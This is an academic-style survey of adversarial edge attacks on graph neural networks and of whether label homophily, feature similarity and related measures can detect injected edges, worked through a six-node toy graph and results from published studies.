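# Homophily, feature smoothness and the Laplacian prior as signals for detecting adversarial edges in attributed graphs

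## Graph neural networks and attacks that add edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that forms a network, such as papers linked by citations, people linked by friendship, or accounts linked by payments. To classify an item, the model uses that item's data together with the data of the items linked to it. This usually makes it more accurate than a model that considers each item alone. But it also lets someone who can add a few links change a prediction without changing the item's own data.

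In many real networks, linked items resemble each other, while attackers tend to add links between dissimilar items. Many defences against this kind of tampering rely on this difference. Items can resemble each other in their classes (label homophily) or in their recorded features, and a single number computed from the graph's Laplacian matrix can also express the resemblance for the whole network. The question is how reliably each of these signals distinguishes added links from genuine ones.

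### Attributed graphs and graph convolution

In an attributed graph, every node has a feature vector. Two matrices describe the graph. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row u, column v if an edge joins nodes u and v, and a 0 otherwise. Each row of the feature matrix X is one node's feature vector. In Cora, a widely used citation network, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and a paper's row in X records which of 1,433 words it contains.

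Node classification means predicting every node's class from the labels of a few. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled nodes per class, or about 5% of the papers in the Cora citation network. Training also used the features and edges of all the other papers, including those the model had to classify.

Their graph convolutional network (GCN) is the model that most of the attacks and defences below start from. One layer computes

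H′ = σ(Â H W), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2).

H holds each node's current vector and starts as X. Adding the identity matrix I gives each node an edge to itself, so its own vector counts too, and D̃ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees after that addition. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, where neighbour v contributes to u with weight 1/√(d̃ᵤ d̃ᵥ). W holds the weights learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers, so a node's prediction depends on everything within two steps of it.

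Much of a GCN's accuracy comes from averaging over neighbours. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 80% accuracy for a two-layer GCN and 56% for an ordinary two-layer network that has no access to the edges. This gain depends on neighbours being informative about each other. Older methods built the assumption that linked nodes share a label into their training objective. Kipf and Welling wanted to avoid this because "graph edges need not necessarily encode node similarity", but averaging over neighbours still works most easily when linked nodes are similar.

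### A toy graph

Six nodes are enough to show the mechanism, and they will serve as the running example.

| Node | Class | Features | Neighbours in the clean graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | P | (1,1,0,0) | b, c |
| b | P | (1,0,0,0) | a, c |
| c | P | (1,1,1,0) | a, b, f |
| d | Q | (0,0,1,1) | e, f |
| e | Q | (0,0,0,1) | d, f |
| f | Q | (0,1,1,1) | c, d, e |

The clean edges are ab, ac, bc, de, df, ef and cf. Edge cf is a natural cross-class edge, meaning that it joins nodes of different classes and no attacker added it. The attacker adds one edge, ae.

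Suppose the classifier adds a node's first two features, subtracts the last two, and predicts P when the result is positive. The six nodes score 2, 1, 1, −2, −1 and −1, so it classifies all of them correctly. Now let each node take the plain average of its own score and its neighbours' scores, a simplified graph convolution. In the clean graph, a gets (2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33 and e gets −1.33. Adding the edge ae lowers a's score to 0.75 and raises e's to −0.5. Both predictions are still correct, but e has lost more than half its margin, and two more edges between the classes, be and ce, would bring its score to exactly zero.

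A cross-class edge dilutes the average whether or not an attacker added it. The natural edge cf lowers c's score from 1.33 to 0.75, the same drop that ae causes for a.

### What an attacker may do

An attacker can alter the graph after the model is trained, which is called evasion, or before training, which is called poisoning and also affects the weights the model learns. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) regard poisoning as the realistic case for node classification, because the model trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it has to classify.

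A targeted (or local) attack tries to get one chosen node misclassified, while an untargeted (or global) attack tries to lower accuracy over the whole test set. A targeted attack is direct if it changes the target's own edges. If it changes only other nodes near the target, Zügner and colleagues call it an influencer attack.

A budget Δ limits the number of changes. For edges, the usual condition is ‖A′ − A‖₀ ≤ 2Δ, where A′ is the altered adjacency matrix and the left side counts the entries that differ from A. The factor of 2 is needed because an undirected edge fills two entries. Zügner and colleagues set Δ to the target's number of neighbours plus two. For untargeted attacks, Δ is usually a percentage of the number of edges, often 5%.

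Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Many experiments use a gray-box setting, in which the attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model, and trains a surrogate model to plan the attack. For testing a defence, the most important distinction is between a transfer attack, which the attacker computes against an undefended model and then applies to the defended one, and an adaptive attack, which the attacker computes with knowledge of the defence.

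The attacks discussed so far change edges among existing nodes, but an attacker who cannot alter existing accounts may be able to open new ones. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares the two cases. In a graph modification attack, the budget limits how many edges and features of the original graph may change. In a graph injection attack, it limits how many nodes the attacker may add and how many edges each may have, and the new nodes' features must stay between the smallest and largest values already in the data. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified GNN without defences, injection can do at least as much harm as modification on the same budget. For any edge a modifying attacker would add to a node, an injecting attacker can attach a new node instead, tune its features to have the same effect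 on the prediction, and then tune them further. The injecting attacker therefore controls the features at one end of every new edge.

### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, is one of two attacks from the same group in Munich that recur throughout the literature. This targeted attack trains a GCN without its nonlinearity, then changes one edge or feature at a time. Each time, it picks the permitted change that most raises the score of a wrong class relative to the true class for the target node. Permitted changes must leave the graph's degree distribution nearly unchanged and must not give a node a word that is unlikely to occur with the words it already has.

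*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, an untargeted poisoning attack that treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter, a setting tuned outside the training run. Metattack differentiates the attacker's loss through the training process, flips the edge whose gradient indicates the most damage, and repeats until it has used its budget.

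Both attacks seriously harm an undefended GCN. On Cora-ML, a larger relative of Cora, Nettack cut the share of target nodes that a retrained GCN classified correctly from 90% to 1%. Connecting the targets to random nodes of other classes, with the same budget, reduced it only to 61%, so the choice of edge matters a good deal. Metattack changed 5% of the edges of the same graph and raised the GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, changing 5% of the edges made the GCN perform worse than a classifier that uses only node features and so cannot be harmed by injected edges.

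Metattack lowers accuracy almost entirely through its effect on training. Zügner and Günnemann altered 25% of Cora-ML's edges, then swapped the weights trained on the clean and poisoned graphs. Weights from the clean graph still gave about 83% accuracy on the poisoned graph, compared with 85% on the clean one, while weights from the poisoned graph gave only about 50% on the clean graph. A defence that discards bad edges only after training would leave the damaged weights in place.

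These figures somewhat overstate how well the attacks work. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, reran seven attacks in more than 453,000 experiments and found that the usual way of picking target nodes leaves out well-connected ones. Against undefended models, the attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of high-degree nodes, as one would expect if a few added neighbours barely change an average over many. Nettack still performed well on the citation graphs, where it was the strongest evasion attack in 36 of 48 settings with budgets of two to five edges.

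### The benchmark graphs

Most of the evidence is from six graphs. Their sizes come from Kipf and Welling for the citation networks, Zügner and colleagues for Polblogs, and Ngo and colleagues for the two Wikipedia graphs.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Classes | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | Papers and citations; features are words, classes are topics |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | The same kind of network, sparser, with 3,703 word features |
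| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | A larger citation network with only 500 features |
| Polblogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 | Political blogs from the 2004 US election and their links; no features |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 | Wikipedia articles and their links; features are nouns, classes are bands of monthly traffic |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 | As Chameleon, on another topic and far denser |

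Reported graph sizes vary between papers because studies of attacks often keep only a graph's largest connected component, which reduces Cora to 2,485 nodes. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 74% and 80% of edges in the three citation networks, reduced in this way, join papers of the same class. Polblogs has no node features for a defence to compare.

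Chameleon and Squirrel serve as the standard heterophilous graphs, meaning graphs whose edges have no marked tendency to join nodes of the same class. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found, in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, that more than half the nodes in each are duplicates, with the same links and the same traffic figure as some other node. Copies of the same article appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by matching link patterns. One common GNN classified 75% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly, but only 46% of the other nodes. Platonov and colleagues released filtered versions, but the originals remain in use. For example, *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) uses the originals for its main results and reports the filtered graphs in an appendix, where a GCN scores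 about 35% on each.

### The detection argument

Nettack checks a new edge against the degree distribution and new words against a node's existing words. Neither check compares the words of the two nodes an edge joins, so the attack can connect two papers with no words in common, as long as the edge passes the degree check.

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* reported this early, in 2019. For one attacked node, it plots the Jaccard similarity across each edge, which is the number of features the two ends share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Only edges the attacker added had a similarity of zero. In the toy graph, too, the ends of all seven clean edges share at least one feature, even those of cf, while a and e share none.

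Defenders developed a general method from observations like this one. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) describe a theme common to several defences, which is to find a property that separates clean edges from adversarial ones, such as high versus low feature similarity, and filter edges by it. They add that the property often comes from studying a single attack, such as Nettack. The reasoning behind the method has five premises.

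1. Clean edges mostly join nodes of one class.
2. A node's class shows in its features.
3. Harmful injected edges join nodes of different classes.
4. Few clean edges look equally odd.
5. The attacker does not pick edges or features that look ordinary.

If all five premises hold, an edge between nodes with unlike features is probably an injected one, and pruning such edges (deleting them or setting their weight to zero) removes most of the attack with little damage to the graph. The first two premises explain why clean edges should join nodes with similar features, and the second and third explain why injected edges should not. The fourth reduces false alarms. The fifth concerns the attacker's behaviour and matters most when the attacker knows which filter is in place. The following sections test each premise.

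## Label homophily and feature similarity are different properties

Premise 1 of the detection argument is that clean edges mostly join nodes of the same class. A defender has few class labels, so they usually compare features instead. Premise 2, that a node's features reflect its class, is meant to justify this substitution. Whether it does depends on how closely label agreement and feature similarity are correlated, and checking this requires measuring both.

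### Measuring label homophily

The edge homophily ratio h is the share of edges whose two ends have the same class:

h = (number of edges uv with yᵤ = yᵥ) / (number of edges),

where yᵤ is the class of node u. The clean toy graph has seven edges, and only cf joins different classes, so h = 6/7, or about 0.86. Adding the edge ae lowers it to 6/8.

The value of h is hard to interpret without knowing what random wiring would give. If a graph has C classes of equal size and its edges ignore class, an edge joins two nodes of the same class with probability 1/C. Zhu and colleagues call a graph homophilous when h is far above 1/C, heterophilous when it is far below, and weakly heterophilous when the two are about equal. Cora has seven classes, so 1/C is about 0.14, while its actual h is about 0.8.

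A graph with a high h can still have many cross-class edges. The Cora-ML graph that Mujkanovic and colleagues used has 5,069 edges and an h of 0.804, so about 990 of its natural edges are cross-class. An attacker with a 5% budget adds at most about 250 edges. A defender who knew every true label and deleted every cross-class edge would therefore delete about four natural edges for each injected one. Those deletions may not hurt accuracy, since natural cross-class edges also dilute the average. But the fact that an edge joins two classes is weak evidence that an attacker added it.

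Node homophily is the share of a node's neighbours that have its class, averaged over all nodes. In the toy graph the share is 2/3 for c and f and 1 for the other four nodes, so the average is 8/9. The individual shares matter more for detection than the average. *AGS-GNN* (2024) plots them for one homophilous and one heterophilous graph, and both graphs contain some nodes that mostly link to their own class and some that mostly do not. A cross-class edge can therefore be unusual at one node and ordinary at another in the same graph.

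Raw h is misleading when classes differ in size. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives the example of two 100-node graphs where every pair of nodes is linked with probability 0.5. If the classes split 50:50, the expected h is 0.5. If they split 98:2, it is 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.96, even though the edges are still independent of class.

Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, recommend a corrected version, adjusted homophily, which network scientists have long used under the name assortativity coefficient. It compares h with a random graph in which every node keeps its degree. Let D_k be the total degree of the nodes in class k. A random edge end lands in class k with probability D_k/2|E|, where |E| is the number of edges, so the chance that both ends share a class is

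s = Σ_k (D_k / 2|E|)².

Adjusted homophily is then

h_adj = (h − s) / (1 − s).

h_adj equals 1 when every edge joins two nodes of the same class and is about 0 when edges are placed without regard to class. In the toy graph, each class has half the total degree, so s = 1/2 and h_adj = (6/7 − 1/2)/(1/2) = 5/7.

Platonov and colleagues computed both numbers for a few dozen real graphs. These five show how far apart they can be:

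| Graph | Classes | h | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| github (developers who follow each other) | 2 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| questions | 2 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

By raw h, the questions graph is more homophilous than Cora, but its adjusted value of 0.02 means that random wiring would produce an h of about 0.84. An attacker could therefore add edges to that graph at random and barely change h. The correction is small on the citation networks, which helps because the attack literature mostly quotes raw figures. *Graph Neural Networks for Graphs with Heterophily* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022; updated March 2025), a survey, notes that edge and node homophily are still the popular measures.

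Adjusted homophily has its own flaw as a signal of tampering, because it can rise when an edge is added between two classes. Suppose a graph with four classes has ten edges between the third and fourth classes and one edge inside the fourth. Its adjusted homophily is −0.83. Adding an edge between the first and second classes raises the score to −0.6. Platonov and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the score is above 0.5, so the citation networks are not affected, but in a graph with low homophily an attack could raise the score. Mironov and Prokhorenkova designed unbiased homophily to avoid this problem. It compares the number of edges between each pair of classes with the number expected from the edges inside them. On the toy graph it also gives 5/7.

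All of these measures describe only classes and edges. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) reports adjusted homophily for its datasets but warns that it describes graph structure and does not directly measure how informative or reliable the neighbours' features are.

### Measuring feature similarity

Feature similarity is defined for a pair of nodes and doesn't require labels. Three measures are common. For two papers with binary word features, let M₁₁ be the number of words that both contain, M₁₀ the number that only the first contains, and M₀₁ the number that only the second contains.

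- Jaccard similarity, already met in the first section, is M₁₁ / (M₁₁ + M₁₀ + M₀₁) in this notation.
- Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For binary vectors it comes to M₁₁ / √(nᵤnᵥ), where nᵤ and nᵥ are the numbers of words in the two papers.
- Squared Euclidean distance is ‖xᵤ − xᵥ‖², the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. For binary vectors it is just M₁₀ + M₀₁.

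The table lists every edge in the toy graph. Edges with identical values share a row, and the last two rows show edges that the attacker might have added instead of ae.

| Edge | Classes | Jaccard | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab, de | same | 1/2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| ac, df | same | 2/3 | 0.82 | 1 |
| bc, ef | same | 1/3 | 0.58 | 2 |
| cf (natural) | different | 1/2 | 0.67 | 2 |
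| ae (injected) | different | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| af | different | 1/4 | 0.41 | 3 |
| be | different | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In this graph, the natural cross-class edge cf has a Jaccard similarity of 1/2, higher than the 1/3 of bc, which joins two nodes in class P. So no Jaccard threshold removes cf and keeps all six same-class edges, and the same is true of cosine similarity.

The measures also rank edges differently. Edges ae and af both have squared distance 3, but their Jaccard similarities are 0 and 1/4, because a shares no words with e and one with f. Squared distance counts only the words that differ, so it cannot be large between two short word lists, even unrelated ones. Edge be joins two nodes with one word each and none in common, yet its squared distance is 2, the same as for the genuine edge bc.

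This is why Jaccard suits binary word features. It sets the overlap against the length of the lists, and it leaves out the many words that neither paper contains, which for two papers in Cora means most of the 1,433. It does not carry over to dense embeddings, the vectors of real numbers that a language model or other network produces from a text. Almost every entry of such a vector is nonzero, so if "nonzero" counts as "present", every pair of nodes has a Jaccard similarity of 1. *GANI* (2022), a paper on attacks that inject nodes, runs into this with Cora-ML and Pubmed, whose features it treats as continuous, and replaces Jaccard with cosine for both. (*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, by contrast, treats Cora-ML's features as binary words, so it is worth checking which version of a graph a study used.)

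Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so (1,2) and (2,4) have a cosine of 1 even though their squared distance is 5. Cosine is usually the safer choice for embeddings, where length often has little to do with content. Squared distance makes sense when all the features are on a comparable scale, and summing it over all edges conveniently gives a single energy for the whole graph.

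Chen and colleagues compare a node with its whole neighbourhood, defining its homophily as the similarity, for instance the cosine, between its own features and a degree-weighted sum of its neighbours' features. For node a in the toy graph, this is 0.87 before the attack and 0.81 after it. The score drops only slightly, even though the edge ae has a Jaccard similarity of zero, because b and c are still neighbours of a. A single dissimilar neighbour changes the score less when the node has more genuine neighbours.

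### Does class show in the features?

In one sense, premise 2 clearly holds for the citation networks. In *Graph as a Feature*, Delarue, Bonald and Viard (2024) trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on node features alone, using many more labels than the usual 20 per class. It classified 77% of Cora, 72% of Citeseer and 85% of Pubmed correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a node the class of the nodes most like it, reached 71%, 67% and 80% on features. So papers with very similar features are usually in the same class. On Actor, a network of actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages, the two methods reached only 36% and 30%, so premise 2 holds poorly there.

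An edge filter, however, looks for pairs of nodes with very dissimilar features and infers that their classes differ. The nearest-neighbour result doesn't support this inference, because it concerns only the most similar pairs.

Similarity between word features is coarse at the low end. Two papers that each contain 20 of Cora's 1,433 words, chosen at random, would have no word in common about three times out of four. Papers on the same topic share more vocabulary, but with so few words per paper, the difference between a same-class pair and a cross-class pair can be only a word or two. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* reports that when Nettack attacked node 200 of Cora-ML, it removed an edge to a node the paper describes as similar, and the Jaccard similarity of that pair was 0.113. Genuine neighbours may thus have a similarity only a little above zero, and the same paper acknowledges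 that clean graphs contain a few edges with a similarity of exactly zero.

Delarue and colleagues also measured feature homophily by averaging the cosine similarity between each node and its neighbours, then averaging over all nodes. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the graphs on which most defences based on feature similarity built their reputations, have high label homophily but low feature homophily. The two properties vary separately, since a co-authorship network and a co-purchase network have medium to high values of both, while Cornell and Wisconsin have low label homophily and medium feature homophily. A defender needs linked papers to be more alike than random pairs. A low average cosine doesn't show whether they are, because sparse word vectors have low cosines with almost all others and Delarue and colleagues make no correction for chance.

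*Feature Distribution on Graph Topology Mediates the Effect of Graph Convolution* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) controls for class by subtracting the class average from each node's features, then compares the node's distance to its neighbours with its distance to random nodes. The resulting score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neighbours are no closer than random nodes. Over 24 benchmark graphs, the score's average size was 0.06 and all but one graph scored below 0.13, so neighbours were barely more alike than random nodes after controlling for class.

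The toy graph has the same pattern. The average feature vector is (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) for class P and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for class Q. After we subtract each node's class average from its features, the distance is 1 between a and b and 0.75 between a and e. The injected edge a–e now joins more similar nodes than the genuine edge a–b, so it stood out before only because its endpoints are in different classes.

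This result both supports and weakens premise 2. It suggests that any resemblance between neighbours comes mostly from their shared class, so feature similarity is at least a proxy for shared class. But the features then contain little else that could separate genuine edges from injected ones. If an attacker joins two nodes of the same class, their features will be about as similar as those of true neighbours.

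Lee and colleagues also report that their score correlates only weakly with label homophily across the 24 graphs (r = 0.29, not statistically significant). Their score removes the effect of class on purpose, so this result does not show that raw feature similarity is unrelated to label homophily. Zheng, Luan and Chen (2024) point out in *What Is Missing In Homophily?* that if features depend on class and edges join nodes of the same class, linked nodes will have similar features for that reason alone. An uncorrected measure of feature similarity therefore partly repeats label homophily. A defender without labels relies on this overlap, although it is a nuisance for researchers who want to measure the two properties separately.

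Polblogs has no features, so the usual workaround is to give each blog an identity vector, with a single 1 in a position of its own. Any two blogs then have a Jaccard similarity of 0, a cosine of 0 and a squared distance of 2, so a threshold on any of these would delete every edge or none. *DefenseVGAE* (2020) lists the need for node features as a limitation of Jaccard filtering. Label homophily is still well defined for Polblogs because every blog has a political leaning. Premise 1 can therefore hold there, but the dataset has no features to which premise 2 could apply.

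### What a defender can use in place of labels

A defender who had every label could look for cross-class edges directly, without using features. But the standard Cora set-up labels only 140 of 2,708 papers. If those papers are spread at random with respect to the citations, both ends are labelled for about 0.27% of edges, or about 15 of 5,429. For the rest, the defender needs a substitute for the labels. Attackers often lack labels too, and Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for defining homophily by features.

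Using the features directly helps because an attacker who can only add edges cannot change them. However, the method raises false alarms on edges between same-class papers with few words in common, misses edges between cross-class papers with similar words, and cannot be used on graphs without features. It also depends on the quality of the features. *Self-Guided Robust Graph Structure Refinement* (2024) finds that defences that rely heavily on node features lose accuracy when those features are noisy or have been attacked.

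The alternative is to predict the missing labels with a model and treat the predictions as true. *Are All Edges Necessary?* (2022) collects five ways of scoring edges, two of which need such a model trained beforehand. Zhu and colleagues offer some support for this idea. They found that, on real graphs, the classes a GNN predicts explain which edges attackers choose, even where the predictions are wrong.

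But predictions are often wrong, and classifying an edge depends on two of them. The network from the first section that ignored all edges classified 56% of nodes correctly. If its errors at the two ends of an edge were independent, it would get both ends right for only 31% of same-class edges. It might predict the same wrong class at both ends of some others, but it would still mark a large share of same-class edges as cross-class. Independence is probably too pessimistic an assumption, since linked papers may both be easy or both be hard to classify. More labels also improve accuracy a lot.

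A GCN predicts labels more accurately, at 80%, because it uses the edges, but those edges may be adversarial. Suppose an attacker links a target to several nodes of another class and the GCN then assigns the target to that class. By predicted label, the injected edges now join nodes of the same class, while the target's genuine edges appear to join different classes. A defender who prunes by those predictions would delete the genuine edges and keep the injected ones. Predictions from a feature-only baseline avoid this problem, but they are wrong for 44% of the nodes.

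## Why effective attacks join nodes of different classes

Premise 3 of the detection argument is that harmful injected edges join nodes of different classes. If same-class edges could do as much harm, an attacker would use those, and comparing the two ends of an edge would not help detect them. We can expect the premise to hold because averaging over neighbours works much like a vote.

### Counting votes

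Suppose every node's features reveal its class exactly, so a node in class P scores +1 and a node in class Q scores −1. The model averages a node's own score with its neighbours' scores and predicts P when the average is above zero. Node a in the toy graph starts with three scores of +1, its own and those of b and c.

| Change at node a | Votes for P | Votes for Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 1 |
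| Add one Q neighbour | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Add two Q neighbours | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Add three Q neighbours | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Delete ab | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete ab and ac | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One or two injected neighbours weaken the prediction for a without changing it. Three produce a tie, and a fourth would flip the prediction if the toy graph had a fourth Q node. Deleting edges never flips it, because a's own vote remains and no node votes against it. The feature scores from the first section lead to the same result. Linking a to d, e and f lowers its average from 1.33 to zero, while deleting both of its edges raises it to 2, a's own score.

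A node with s neighbours of its own class and r of the other class has a lead of 1 + s − r votes. Adding a cross-class edge cuts the lead by one, and so does deleting a same-class edge. But after s deletions no same-class edges remain, so deletion alone flips only nodes with at least two cross-class neighbours. Adding edges gives an attacker far more options. In the 2,485-node version of Cora, an attacker could link any paper to roughly 2,000 papers on other topics.

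Adding an edge also does more damage than deleting one while the node is still safely classified. Suppose a node has four neighbours of its own class and one of another, and the model's confidence is the share of neighbours in the node's own class, here 80%. Adding a cross-class neighbour lowers the confidence to 4/6, or 67%. Deleting a same-class neighbour lowers it only to 3/4, or 75%, because each remaining neighbour counts for more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) prove this for small changes in edge weight in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, and conclude that attacks which follow the gradient, as Metattack does, will use almost their whole budget to add cross-class edges. The advantage shrinks as the majority narrows. With three same-class neighbours and two others, either change gives 50%, and once the node's own class is tied or in the minority, deletion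 does more damage.

The same counting explains why nodes with few neighbours are the easiest to attack. If all d neighbours of a node share its class, the attacker needs d + 2 new edges to flip it. Five edges are enough for a node with three neighbours but make little difference to one with thirty. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang et al., 2025) reaches the same conclusion, assuming that every injected edge adds the same amount of noise.

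Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack a budget of the target's number of neighbours plus two, which is exactly what this count requires. With that budget, only 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with more than 100 were still classified correctly. So high-degree nodes are safe only when the budget doesn't grow with their degree, as in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, where attacks on them mostly failed.

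Real attackers often need fewer edges than the count suggests. The average Cora paper has about four links, so it should take six injected edges to change its predicted class. Nettack needed only about three changes, to edges and features combined, before its surrogate model misclassified the target. One reason is that a GCN gives a neighbour less weight as that neighbour's degree grows. For a target that has four neighbours after the attack, an injected neighbour with one other link gets a weight of 0.26, while one with 20 other links gets 0.10. An attacker can therefore do more with low-degree nodes than with high-degree ones. Zügner and Günnemann found that Metattack has a slight tendency to connect low-degree nodes, but the tendency is too weak to separate injected edges from genuine ones.

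### A theorem for two layers

The voting model has one layer and no trained weights. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of the result for a model with two layers and trained weights, under these assumptions:

- **Features:** each node's features are a noisy code for its class, x = p · onehot(y) + ((1 − p)/C) · **1**. Here C is the number of classes, onehot(y) has a single 1 in the position of class y, and **1** is a vector of ones. At p = 1 the features are the class label itself, and at p = 0 they carry no information.
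- **Neighbours:** a share h of every node's neighbours belong to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes. The graph is homophilous, or at least no worse than random, so h ≥ 1/C.
- **Degrees:** all nodes around the training nodes and the target have the same degree d. The node at the other end of the changed edge may have a different degree, but the model must classify it correctly.
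- **Model:** a GCN without its nonlinearity averages each node with its neighbours twice and then multiplies by a weight matrix W.
- **Attack:** the attacker makes one change, after training.

The attack loss measures harm as the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class. It is −1 for a confident correct prediction and positive for a wrong one.

By Theorem 1, a change to the graph's edges raises the target's attack loss only if it adds a cross-class edge (or path) to the target or removes a same-class one. Changing the target's own edges also raises the loss more than changing edges further away.

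The proof starts with training. Under these assumptions, all training nodes of one class have the same features after averaging, so some weight matrix maps each class exactly to its label. Zhu and colleagues write out this matrix, change one edge, multiply the new averages by the same weights and check whether the loss rises or falls.

A special case shows why linking nodes of different classes raises the attack loss. Let there be two classes, no natural cross-class edges and the same degree d everywhere. Averaging twice gives each two-step walk from the target a weight of 1/(d + 1)², where staying put counts as a step. Suppose the attacker links target v to a node u in the other class. This adds d + 2 walks from v that end in the wrong class. One stays at v and then crosses to u, one crosses to u and stays there, and d cross to u and move on to one of its neighbours. The attack loss therefore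 rises by (d + 2)/(d + 1)², which is 0.44 for d = 2 and about 0.10 for d = 10. An edge between u and one of v's neighbours adds only one such walk, which is why influencer attacks are weaker.

When some natural edges cross classes, a few of these new walks lead back to the target's own class, but they cannot outweigh the others as long as h is at least 1/C. Below 1/C, the sign can reverse when both nodes have high degrees, a case Zhu and colleagues treat in a second theorem.

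The theorem gives no reason to prefer adding edges to deleting them. Zhu and colleagues simplify the algebra by holding the averaging weights fixed when an edge changes, and then adding a cross-class edge and deleting a same-class edge raise the loss by exactly the same amount. The advantage of adding comes from the changing denominator in the voting model and from the much larger choice of nodes to link to. The theorem also assumes premise 2, that features encode class. And it is about evasion attacks, whereas Metattack does most of its damage through training.

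### What attackers do on real graphs

Zhu and colleagues checked the theorem with Nettack, which attacks a linear two-layer model much like the one in the proof. They drew three sets of 60 random target nodes from each graph and let the attacker change one edge per target. They examined the effective attacks on targets that a GCN had classified correctly on the clean graph.

| Graph | Effective changes | Additions | Changes that lowered homophily |
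|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 153 | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% |

So there was one deletion in 424 changes, and every change went in the direction the theorem predicts.

Some of these cross-class edges would arise by chance, because most pairs of papers are on different topics. Based on the homophily values in the previous section, random wiring would make about 83% of new edges cross-class on Cora, 79% on Citeseer and 65% on Pubmed. Pubmed is therefore the most convincing case, since all 153 of its new edges were cross-class, which could not plausibly result from random choices.

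The evidence from Metattack is weaker. Zügner and Günnemann sorted its changes to Cora-ML by type:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |
| Edges deleted | 15.3% | 3.9% |

About 87% of the changes lowered homophily, and the other 13% raised it. Of the added edges, 88% were cross-class. Cora-ML has seven classes, so if they were equal in size, about 86% of random additions would be cross-class. Metattack's additions are thus hardly more cross-class than random ones. Defenders can still use homophily to detect them because only about 20% of the graph's clean edges are cross-class. But even a defender who knew every label and deleted all cross-class edges would miss about 12% of Metattack's additions.

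Mujkanovic and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against several defences and found that the strongest attack on every model mostly added edges. Deletions mattered much more in their targeted attacks than in their untargeted ones. This is consistent with the single deletion in Zhu and colleagues' test, which allowed only one change per target, when most targets would still have had a comfortable lead. The voting model suggests that deletion becomes competitive when the lead is nearly gone, which would happen more often in a targeted attack with a larger budget.

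Measuring h for the whole graph shows much less than looking at individual edges. If an attacker adds Δ cross-class edges to a graph with |E| edges, h falls to h · |E|/(|E| + Δ). With a 5% budget, h for Liu and colleagues' Cora graph would fall from 0.744 to about 0.71. They measured 0.702 after their attack, while a GCN's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 68.7%. A defender who saw only the attacked graph would have no reason to find an h of 0.70 suspicious. Attacks on a few chosen nodes are even harder to detect from graph-wide measures. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy on target nodes while edge and node homophily stayed nearly unchanged.

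### Cross-class edges that do little harm

By Theorem 1, effective attacks on a homophilous graph reduce homophily, but a change that reduces homophily is not necessarily an effective attack.

DICE ("delete internally, connect externally") is a simple baseline that decides at random, for each change, whether to delete an edge between two nodes of the same class or add one between two nodes of different classes. It knows all the true labels, which Metattack does not. Even so, with 5% of Cora-ML's edges changed, DICE raised a GCN's error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, against 7.9 for Metattack. The comparison is a little unfair because about half of DICE's changes are deletions, but Zügner and Günnemann conclude that class difference alone cannot explain why their attack is so destructive, and they leave the full explanation open.

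Cross-class edges can even help if there are enough of them and they follow a pattern. In *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2021) added cross-class edges to Cora according to a fixed rule for each class. Papers in the first class, for example, got new neighbours from only two other classes, half from each. As they added edges, the GCN's accuracy first fell and then rose. When h had dropped from 0.81 to 0.25, accuracy reached 86%, higher than on the original graph.

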